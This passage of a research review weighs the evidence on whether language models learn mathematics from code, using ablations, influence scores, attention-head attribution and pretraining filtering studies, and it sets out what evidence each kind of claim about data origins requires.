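Removing maths text cut the MATH-500 score by more than 60% in every model, while removing pure code raised it by 2.8 to 7.4 points. This is the most direct evidence in any of these studies against the claim that mathematical ability comes mainly from code, at least for code without explanations.

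The evidence that pure code harms maths is weaker. On OlympiadBench, all four models did better when trained with code, which contradicts the 47% loss in the main text, although Zhao and colleagues describe the two sets of results as consistent. Averaged over all the maths tests, the models trained without code scored 1.3 to 5.0 points higher. The appendix also contains at least one mistake. Outside maths, it gives the two mixture-of-experts models the same average score to two decimal places in every category, although their scores on the individual tests differ.

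Even if code reliably harms mathematical performance, the reason may be that it displaces more useful data, and not that a model learns anything wrong about mathematics from it. If code made up 20% of the corpus, removing it would increase every other kind of data by a quarter, including maths text and Code-NL. The experiment therefore compares code with a mixture that contains maths, as in the example where a useful source lowers the score. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and describe their results as effects of substitution within a fixed budget. In the experiments of Petty and colleagues, code replaced general web text, which contains far less mathematics. Code could easily be more useful for arithmetic than average web text and less useful for competition problems than a mixture that includes maths.

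The definitions differ as well. In the main experiments of Aryabumi and colleagues, a fifth of the code data was markup, and more than half of the markup files were in Markdown, a format that people use mainly for documentation. Their own tests of different kinds of code fit the explanation that Zhao and colleagues propose. Starting from models trained only on ordinary code from the web, they replaced part of it with other material:

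| Replacement | Share replaced | Change in reasoning | Change in coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub issues, StackExchange and notebooks | 15% | +6.3% | −9.4% |
| Markdown, HTML and other markup | 20% | +2.8% | −15.7% |
| Verified synthetic Python problems | 10% | +9.0% | +44.9% |

Data that mixes code with prose improved reasoning and made coding worse. But the synthetic Python problems helped reasoning most, so the amount of prose cannot be the only factor. These models also had almost no ordinary text in their training data, and adding some would probably have helped them regardless of its topic.

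Zhao and colleagues did not test their explanation directly, since they never removed the mixed text (Code-NL) from the training data to measure how much it contributes. Their experiments show only what pure code adds when the mixed text is already there.

The effect on coding is clearer. Without pure code, the 32-expert model's score on the programming test HumanEval fell from 47.0% to 17.7%, and the 5B model's fell from 48.8% to 25.0%. Removing maths text instead lowered the first model's score to 38.4% and left the second's almost unchanged at 49.4%. According to the main text, maths data makes models worse at CruxEval, a test of reasoning about code, but in the appendix all four models did better with maths data than without.

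### Structured maths text

If the useful part of code is its structure, maths text with a similar structure should help even if it contains no programs. To find such text, Zhao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell 200,000 code samples from 200,000 samples of ordinary web text. They then ran it on their maths corpus and selected the documents it classified as code-like, which they called "cognitive scaffolds". One example asks for all integers n for which n² + n + 1 divides n⁵ + n² + 1. Its solution has labelled steps that first simplify the larger expression and then reduce the divisibility condition.

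Replacing part of the maths data with these documents, while keeping the total amount of data the same, raised the average maths score by 17.56%. Scores rose by 23.17% on MATH and 47.78% on OlympiadBench, so a model can evidently get much better at hard maths without more code. Scores fell by 6.29% on GSM8K and by about 1% on coding.

It is less clear that structure is the reason. The selected documents were more than five times as long as the average maths document, and their derivations had more steps. The reason may instead be that the solutions were better or harder. Training on equally long and difficult solutions written in plain paragraphs would help separate these explanations. The classifier's reported accuracy of 97% does not help separate them, because it measures how well the classifier distinguishes code from web text, not how well it recognises mathematical reasoning.

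### Changing the structure and wording of code

Another way to find out which property matters is to train models on code that has been damaged in different ways. Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*. They had GPT-4o-mini answer programming instructions in ten languages, producing 120,000 examples, and fine-tuned models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on different versions of the answers. They ran 3,331 experiments.

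The first experiment compared four conditions: no fine-tuning, fine-tuning on code, fine-tuning on general instructions in natural language, and fine-tuning on an equal mixture of the two. Across 14 starting models, code or the mixture gave the best result on 86% of the maths and code-understanding tasks. Two of the four conditions include code, so one of them would come out best 50% of the time by chance.

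Some altered versions kept a program's layout but changed its wording. The researchers renamed variables to names such as "var_4", replaced keywords with nonsense words, and deleted the comments or replaced them with comments from unrelated programs. For other versions, they changed the program's form by removing all spaces and line breaks, or by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite it as pseudocode, a flowchart or a numbered list of steps in ordinary sentences.

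Nearly all the changes made models perform worse than those trained on unaltered code. On average, changes of form hurt performance more than changes of wording, especially in maths and coding, and Waheed and colleagues conclude that models depend more on the structure of code than on its meaning. But the effects of changing form varied widely. Outside code generation, pseudocode and flowcharts often matched or beat the original programs, while numbered steps in prose generally did worst. The average for changes of form therefore combines rewrites that keep the code's logical structure visible with others that hide it.

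Each numbered list describes the same procedure as the program from which GPT-4o-mini made it, but the two weren't about equally useful, which suggests that procedural knowledge isn't all that matters. An explicit layout of conditions, loops and steps seems to help, even if it isn't a program that runs. Misleading comments did surprisingly little harm, which also suggests that the models learned more from the regular form than from the content of the comments.

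Training on Python often gave the best results on natural-language tasks, while Java and Rust were often among the best for maths. Waheed and colleagues suggest that the extra structural detail in lower-level languages helps with maths. However, the differences between groups of languages were small, and each language had only about 12,000 examples.

These experiments started from models that had already finished pretraining, which for most current models includes a lot of code. Fine-tuning on pseudocode may bring out skills that a model learned from real programs, so pseudocode might not adequately replace those programs in pretraining. When Petty and colleagues included more code in pretraining, their models got better at translating sentences with unfamiliar combinations of words into logical formulas. The extra code hardly affected whether the brackets in those formulas balanced, which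 suggests that the models had learned more than how to produce well-formed syntax. Petty and colleagues also cite earlier work in which training on artificial formal languages, which have no programs or real-world content, improved the same kind of generalisation.

### Agreement and conflict with influence scores

An influence score estimates the effect of giving a document more weight while all other documents keep theirs, whereas a fixed-total ablation replaces the removed documents with other data. A positive average score for code therefore predicts that adding code would help, but code could still help less than the data that replaces it. Predicting the result of the ablation requires subtracting the replacement data's average score from code's, and neither Ruis and colleagues nor Kou and colleagues report the averages needed. The finding that code is common among influential documents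 for maths thus does not conflict with better maths scores after pure code is removed.

The two kinds of evidence agree most closely on text that mixes code with explanation. In the pretraining rankings of Ruis and colleagues, StackExchange was far more overrepresented near the top than other code sources. Zhao and colleagues would classify much of StackExchange as Code-NL, which they kept in every run, so their results are compatible with StackExchange being important for maths and GitHub programs being much less so. Matlin and colleagues found that software documentation ranked low for science and maths questions, which also fits a modest role for programs.

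Documents like the JavaScript function that calculates slopes are harder to reconcile with the ablations. The function ranks high for slope questions and could count as pure code under the stricter definition. If such functions mattered a lot, removing all pure code should have hurt maths more visibly. Perhaps maths text and Code-NL contain enough demonstrations of the same rules that a model can do without the functions. Or the functions may matter for slopes and a few similar topics but have little effect on a broad test such as MATH-500. None of the ablations tested slope questions separately.

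Model size alone cannot explain the disagreement, because the two studies tested overlapping ranges. Aryabumi and colleagues found benefits from code at 470 million and 2.8 billion parameters, while Zhao and colleagues found better average maths scores without code at both 1 and 5 billion. Size still complicates comparisons between these ablations and the influence rankings, which come from models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The tasks differ more than the model sizes do, and arithmetic with a list of possible answers, common-sense questions and competition problems need not benefit from the same data.

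The small arithmetic models learned faster after starting on code than after starting on web text, possibly because of the stage at which the code entered training. Both groups then had the same maths training, so the code replaced only web text. The cooldown results of Aryabumi and colleagues suggest that such a head start can disappear with further training. To connect the ablations to the influence rankings, researchers would need to keep the amount of maths text constant, remove pure code and mixed text separately, and then compute influence scores for the same models on the same questions.

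## What influence scores can and cannot show about origins

Even if a method could perfectly predict the effect of removing any document, its scores would not establish where an ability came from, because other documents might have taught the same thing, or the ability might depend on text that nobody scored.

### Documents that can replace one another

If 1,000 documents in a corpus teach the slope rule equally well, and a model needs any 100 of them to learn it, removing one document changes nothing. Each document then has an influence of zero, and the 1,000 scores add up to zero. Removing 950 documents leaves only 50, which is too few for the model to learn the rule. The scores are correct, but they don't show that the documents taught the model nothing.

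Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, prove a version of this for an idealised model in which any one example provides everything that can be learned from its group. If every group has at least two members, leaving out any single example has no effect, so an example's value depends on the rest of the training set. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, describes the same problem in experiments that switch off parts of a neural network. If either of two parts can produce an answer alone, switching off only one leaves the answer unchanged, so the experiment can miss both causes.

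A document's measured influence may shrink if near-duplicates of it are common, even when researchers average over many training sets. They could train some models on random samples of text that include the document and others on samples that don't, but *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) points out that both kinds of sample would probably contain near-duplicates.

Influence scores can also add up to more than the whole ability, so they are not shares of credit. If a model needs one document for the slope formula and another for subtraction, removing either destroys the ability, so each seems responsible for all of it. Heo and colleagues derive a milder version of this effect for classifiers, in which two similar examples with different labels help more together than their separate effects suggest.

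The Shapley value does divide the credit, by averaging an example's effect over all possible subsets of the data. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) uses it for language models because an example's leave-one-out score drops when a similar example is present. But an example's share of the credit does not predict what happens when a source is removed. In the slope example, each document would get a thousandth of the credit, and removing 500 would leave the ability intact. If the documents contributed independently, each would still get a thousandth, but removing 500 would halve the ability.

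The best reply to the redundancy problem is that real models rarely have such a sharp threshold. Suppose the loss on slope questions is 100/n, where n is the number of slope documents. With 1,000 documents, the loss is 0.1 and each document has an influence of about 0.0001. Adding up the scores of 950 documents gives a predicted loss increase of 0.095 if they are removed. The actual increase is 1.9, which is 20 times as large, but the sum correctly predicts that the loss would rise.

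*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) found this pattern in real data. In each of five datasets, the researchers formed 1,700 groups of training examples, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the data, and retrained the model without each group. Most groups consisted of examples that were similar in some way. The summed influence scores ranked the groups' effects well, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but usually underestimated their size. The models were simple linear classifiers, and the paper also shows that such high correlations need not occur in general. A survey, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), also reports that a group's effect can be much larger than the sum of its members' effects.

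Summed scores may help rank sources, but a source's low sum does not show that a model could do without it. Removing 10%, 50%, 90% and then all of the source from the training data would show how much of it the model needs.

### When the skill formed

Influence functions usually describe only the finished model. They assume that the order of the data doesn't matter, which Lee, Smith and colleagues reject for neural networks. In their theory, a learner moves from an old state to a new one, and p is the probability that it is already in the new state. The influence of one example on another includes a term proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 0.5 and about 25 times smaller when p reaches 0.99. An example that matters greatly during the change may therefore have little influence afterwards. The theory describes an idealised learner, but small arithmetic models behave similarly.

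When Lee and colleagues scored blocks of text at four points in training, worked examples were most overrepresented among the helpful blocks before the model could solve any test problems, and primitive facts (single calculations) as the skill emerged. Once the model had mastered the skill, each kind of text made up roughly the same share of the helpful blocks as of the corpus. These last scores alone would show little difference between arithmetic and web text, although the model could not have learned the skill without arithmetic.

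Researchers can compute scores at several saved checkpoints if the developer has published them. Sampling documents from every stage of training is not enough. Ruis and colleagues did this, but they computed every document's gradient with the final pretrained parameters, so a document from the first week of training was scored on what it would teach the model at the end.

### What a sample can miss

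The models that Ruis and colleagues studied might depend on rare documents outside their sample of 2.5 billion tokens. This objection is more serious the rarer those documents are. In a corpus of 4.6 trillion tokens, the size of OLMo-2's pretraining data, a sample of that size would contain about one token in 1,840. If ten documents explained a method, the sample would miss all of them 99.5% of the time. With 1,000 documents, it would miss them all 58% of the time, and with 10,000, 0.4%.

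A sample of this size is therefore suitable for tracing school mathematics, which many thousands of documents explain. The redundancy helps, since any of those documents can show what kind of text is useful. If only a few papers describe a specialised proof technique, however, the sample would probably contain none of them, and the highest-ranked documents would be about something else.

Documents can also contain useful text that their labels don't reflect. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2 learned some basic French from English documents with occasional French phrases. Similarly, a corpus with no documents labelled as mathematics may contain a lot of arithmetic in recipes, invoices and sports reports. Anyone claiming that a model learned something without a certain kind of text has to check the text itself, not just the source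 labels.

### Mechanisms in the attention layers

Influence scores that hold attention fixed could miss the documents from which a model learned to carry a number from one step of a calculation to the next. But influence functions can also include attention. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) traced individual attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention layer, to training data.

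Most of Chen and colleagues' experiments concern induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated pattern. If "A B" has appeared earlier in a text and the model reads "A" again, an induction head raises the probability of "B". They applied the usual influence formula to a measure of how well a head does this, rather than to an answer, and used gradients and curvature for only that head's parameters. Many of the highest-scoring sequences were very repetitive, such as XML data, tables of records and meaningless strings of repeated letters.

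The researchers then retrained four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They removed the highest-scoring sequences, up to 10% of the training sequences, during the period when the heads normally form. This delayed or weakened the heads, while removing random sequences had almost no effect. Repeating the high-scoring sequences made the heads form sooner. These results are good evidence that the scores identified text that affects the heads.

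The experiments also show how redundant such text can be. Chen and colleagues call the high-scoring sequences necessary, but models trained without them eventually developed heads about as strong, so the sequences affected how soon the heads formed but not whether they did. The heads continued to develop even when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the sequences in the period.

The heads appeared suddenly, although high-scoring sequences were spread evenly over training. Sequences from earlier or later stages also worked as replacements. A skill that appears suddenly was therefore not necessarily caused by special text that the model read at that moment.

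The kind of text seems to matter more than the particular documents. The researchers had a language model find patterns in the 2,000 highest-scoring sequences for the 14-million-parameter model and write programs that generate similar text. Adding this text strengthened the induction heads in all four models by about 10% to 16%. Text based on the largest model's own highest-scoring sequences strengthened that model's induction heads by only 2.6%.

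A document may strengthen an attention head that helps with a mathematical answer without making that answer more likely, because causes don't always form a chain. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who ducks because a boulder is rolling towards them. The hiker survives because of ducking, but doesn't survive because of the boulder. Linking the document to a mathematical ability would therefore require measuring its effect on the answer directly.

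Chen and colleagues also leave indirect effects unresolved. Training text can change an induction head's behaviour by changing other heads that supply its input, but scores based only on the induction head's parameters do not count this effect. The researchers computed scores for OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters as well, but did not retrain those models. They did not trace any mathematical skills.

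### Text written by other models

Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on maths solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. A solution with a high influence score helped the Qwen model, but the score does not cover the training that enabled DeepSeek-R1 to write that solution. The ability may therefore come partly from textbooks, code or practice problems that only DeepSeek-R1 trained on.

A solution's history hardly matters to someone choosing fine-tuning data, because a good solution is useful regardless. It does matter for a claim about origins, because "the model learned this from 17,000 examples" may be true of the student model but leaves out most of the training that produced the examples.

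One could investigate the history by training two teacher models, one with and one without a certain kind of data, having both write solutions to the same problems, and training an identical student on each teacher's solutions. Rathi and Radford mention a related experiment in which researchers made a model unlearn unwanted material, then trained a new model from scratch to imitate it. The new model matched one trained only on acceptable data. This suggests the new model did not recover what the original had unlearned, but the experiment did not show where the original's remaining abilities came from.

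### Supplying an ability or drawing it out

Training data can give a model an ability it lacks or draw out one it has but doesn't normally use. A high influence score could result from either, because it measures a change in the answer's likelihood, not what the model could do beforehand. For example, a worked solution might teach a model the slope rule, or teach a model that already knows the rule to write out its steps.

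Ruis and colleagues did not trace fine-tuning data, partly because earlier studies had found that fine-tuning mainly enhances existing abilities. Rathi and Radford write that training after pretraining only draws out existing abilities. Their claim is probably too strong as a general rule, since fine-tuning can use any text, including text about subjects new to the model.

Researchers can test the model before fine-tuning to see whether it already has the ability. If it succeeds with a better prompt or a few opening words, fine-tuning did not supply the ability. Failure is harder to interpret, because the researchers may not have found the right prompt.

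Rathi and Radford provide stronger evidence by removing a subject from pretraining. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text. A small classifier marked the medical tokens, and the researchers tried three ways of filtering them out:

- Document filtering removed whole documents that the classifier judged to be medical.
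- Loss masking let the model read medical tokens but did not train it to predict them.
- Token removal also replaced the medical tokens with a placeholder, so the model could not read them.

The largest model trained with token removal needed more than 7,000 times as much computation as an unfiltered model to predict medical text equally well. With document filtering, the factor was only about 30, presumably because many medical passages occur in documents about other things. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, did slightly worse in biology, and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

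The researchers also compared the filtered models with one that had trained on medical text and then unlearned it. The unlearned model initially predicted medical text much worse than the filtered ones, but when the researchers trained them all on medical text, it was the first to catch up with the unfiltered model. The largest model with token removal needed 13 times as much medical text to catch up as the unlearned model. Slow relearning is therefore evidence that a model lacks an ability, which poor performance alone does not show.

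However, a model can learn an ability quickly without having had it before. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, earlier training on code made it easier for small models to learn arithmetic but did not teach them any. A relearning test therefore needs a comparison with models whose training was similar but excluded the subject, like Rathi and Radford's filtered models.

The filtering experiment would be hard to repeat for mathematics. Medicine has a distinctive vocabulary, while mathematical reasoning occurs in code, physics, accounting and everyday arguments. A classifier would have to decide whether a JavaScript function that calculates slopes counts as mathematics. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier finds text about medicine, which is not necessarily the text that most improves medical ability. For a skill that depends on general methods, the text about the skill and the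 text that most improves it could differ much more.

### The distance to leading systems

Ruis and colleagues traced maths questions on two-step arithmetic, slopes and linear equations to pretraining documents. By autumn 2026, leading AI systems could solve benchmark problems at the level of mathematical research. None of the influence studies by Grosse, Ruis, Kou, Matlin, Lee and their colleagues covers such problems. Kou and colleagues used the hardest benchmarks in these studies, which were competition problems, but they traced only the fine-tuning data of much smaller models.

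The results for simple problems may not extend to research mathematics. The slope rule takes one line and appears in a huge number of documents, whereas a research problem may need a rare theorem, a long search for an approach and many steps that depend on one another. The model may have learned these from different sources and at different stages of training. Reinforcement learning makes tracing even harder, because the model learns from its own attempts, which no document contains.

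If a developer does not disclose its training data, outsiders cannot compute the documents' gradients, work out whether code is overrepresented among the influential ones, check whether a test problem was in the corpus, or retrain the model with one source left out. These limits remain even when the model's parameters are public. Anyone can download a later version of the 35-billion-parameter model that Ruis and colleagues studied, but its pretraining data is proprietary, so outsiders cannot repeat the ranking. They could score documents from a public corpus, but this would show how the model responds to those documents, not whether it learned from them.

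Models with public training data, such as the OLMo series, do not have this problem. But even a complete analysis of an OLMo model would provide only indirect evidence about a larger system with different data.

### The evidence that each claim needs

| Claim | Evidence needed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "This document helped" | A score for the training run that produced the model, from a method that retraining has confirmed in a similar setting | Whether other documents would have helped just as much |
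| "This source matters" | Lower accuracy after retraining without the whole source, in several runs and with a stated replacement | Whether the source supplied the ability or made it easier to learn |
| "Fine-tuning supplied the ability" | Failure before fine-tuning with many prompts and formats, and slower learning than in a model known to have the ability already | Where the fine-tuning text came from, if another model wrote it |
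| "The ability comes from code" | A definition of code, a large loss of ability when only code is removed and the amount of maths text stays the same, and success after training on code without maths text | Which property of code is responsible |

The claim that mathematical ability comes from code does not meet this standard. The ablations by Zhao and colleagues did not keep the amount of maths text the same. Still, MATH-500 scores rose without pure code, when they should have fallen sharply if the model had learned its mathematics mainly from that code.

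The evidence supports the narrower claims that some code documents make simple maths answers more likely and that early training on code can help a model learn arithmetic faster. Text that mixes code with explanation may contribute much more, but the ablations do not show how much.
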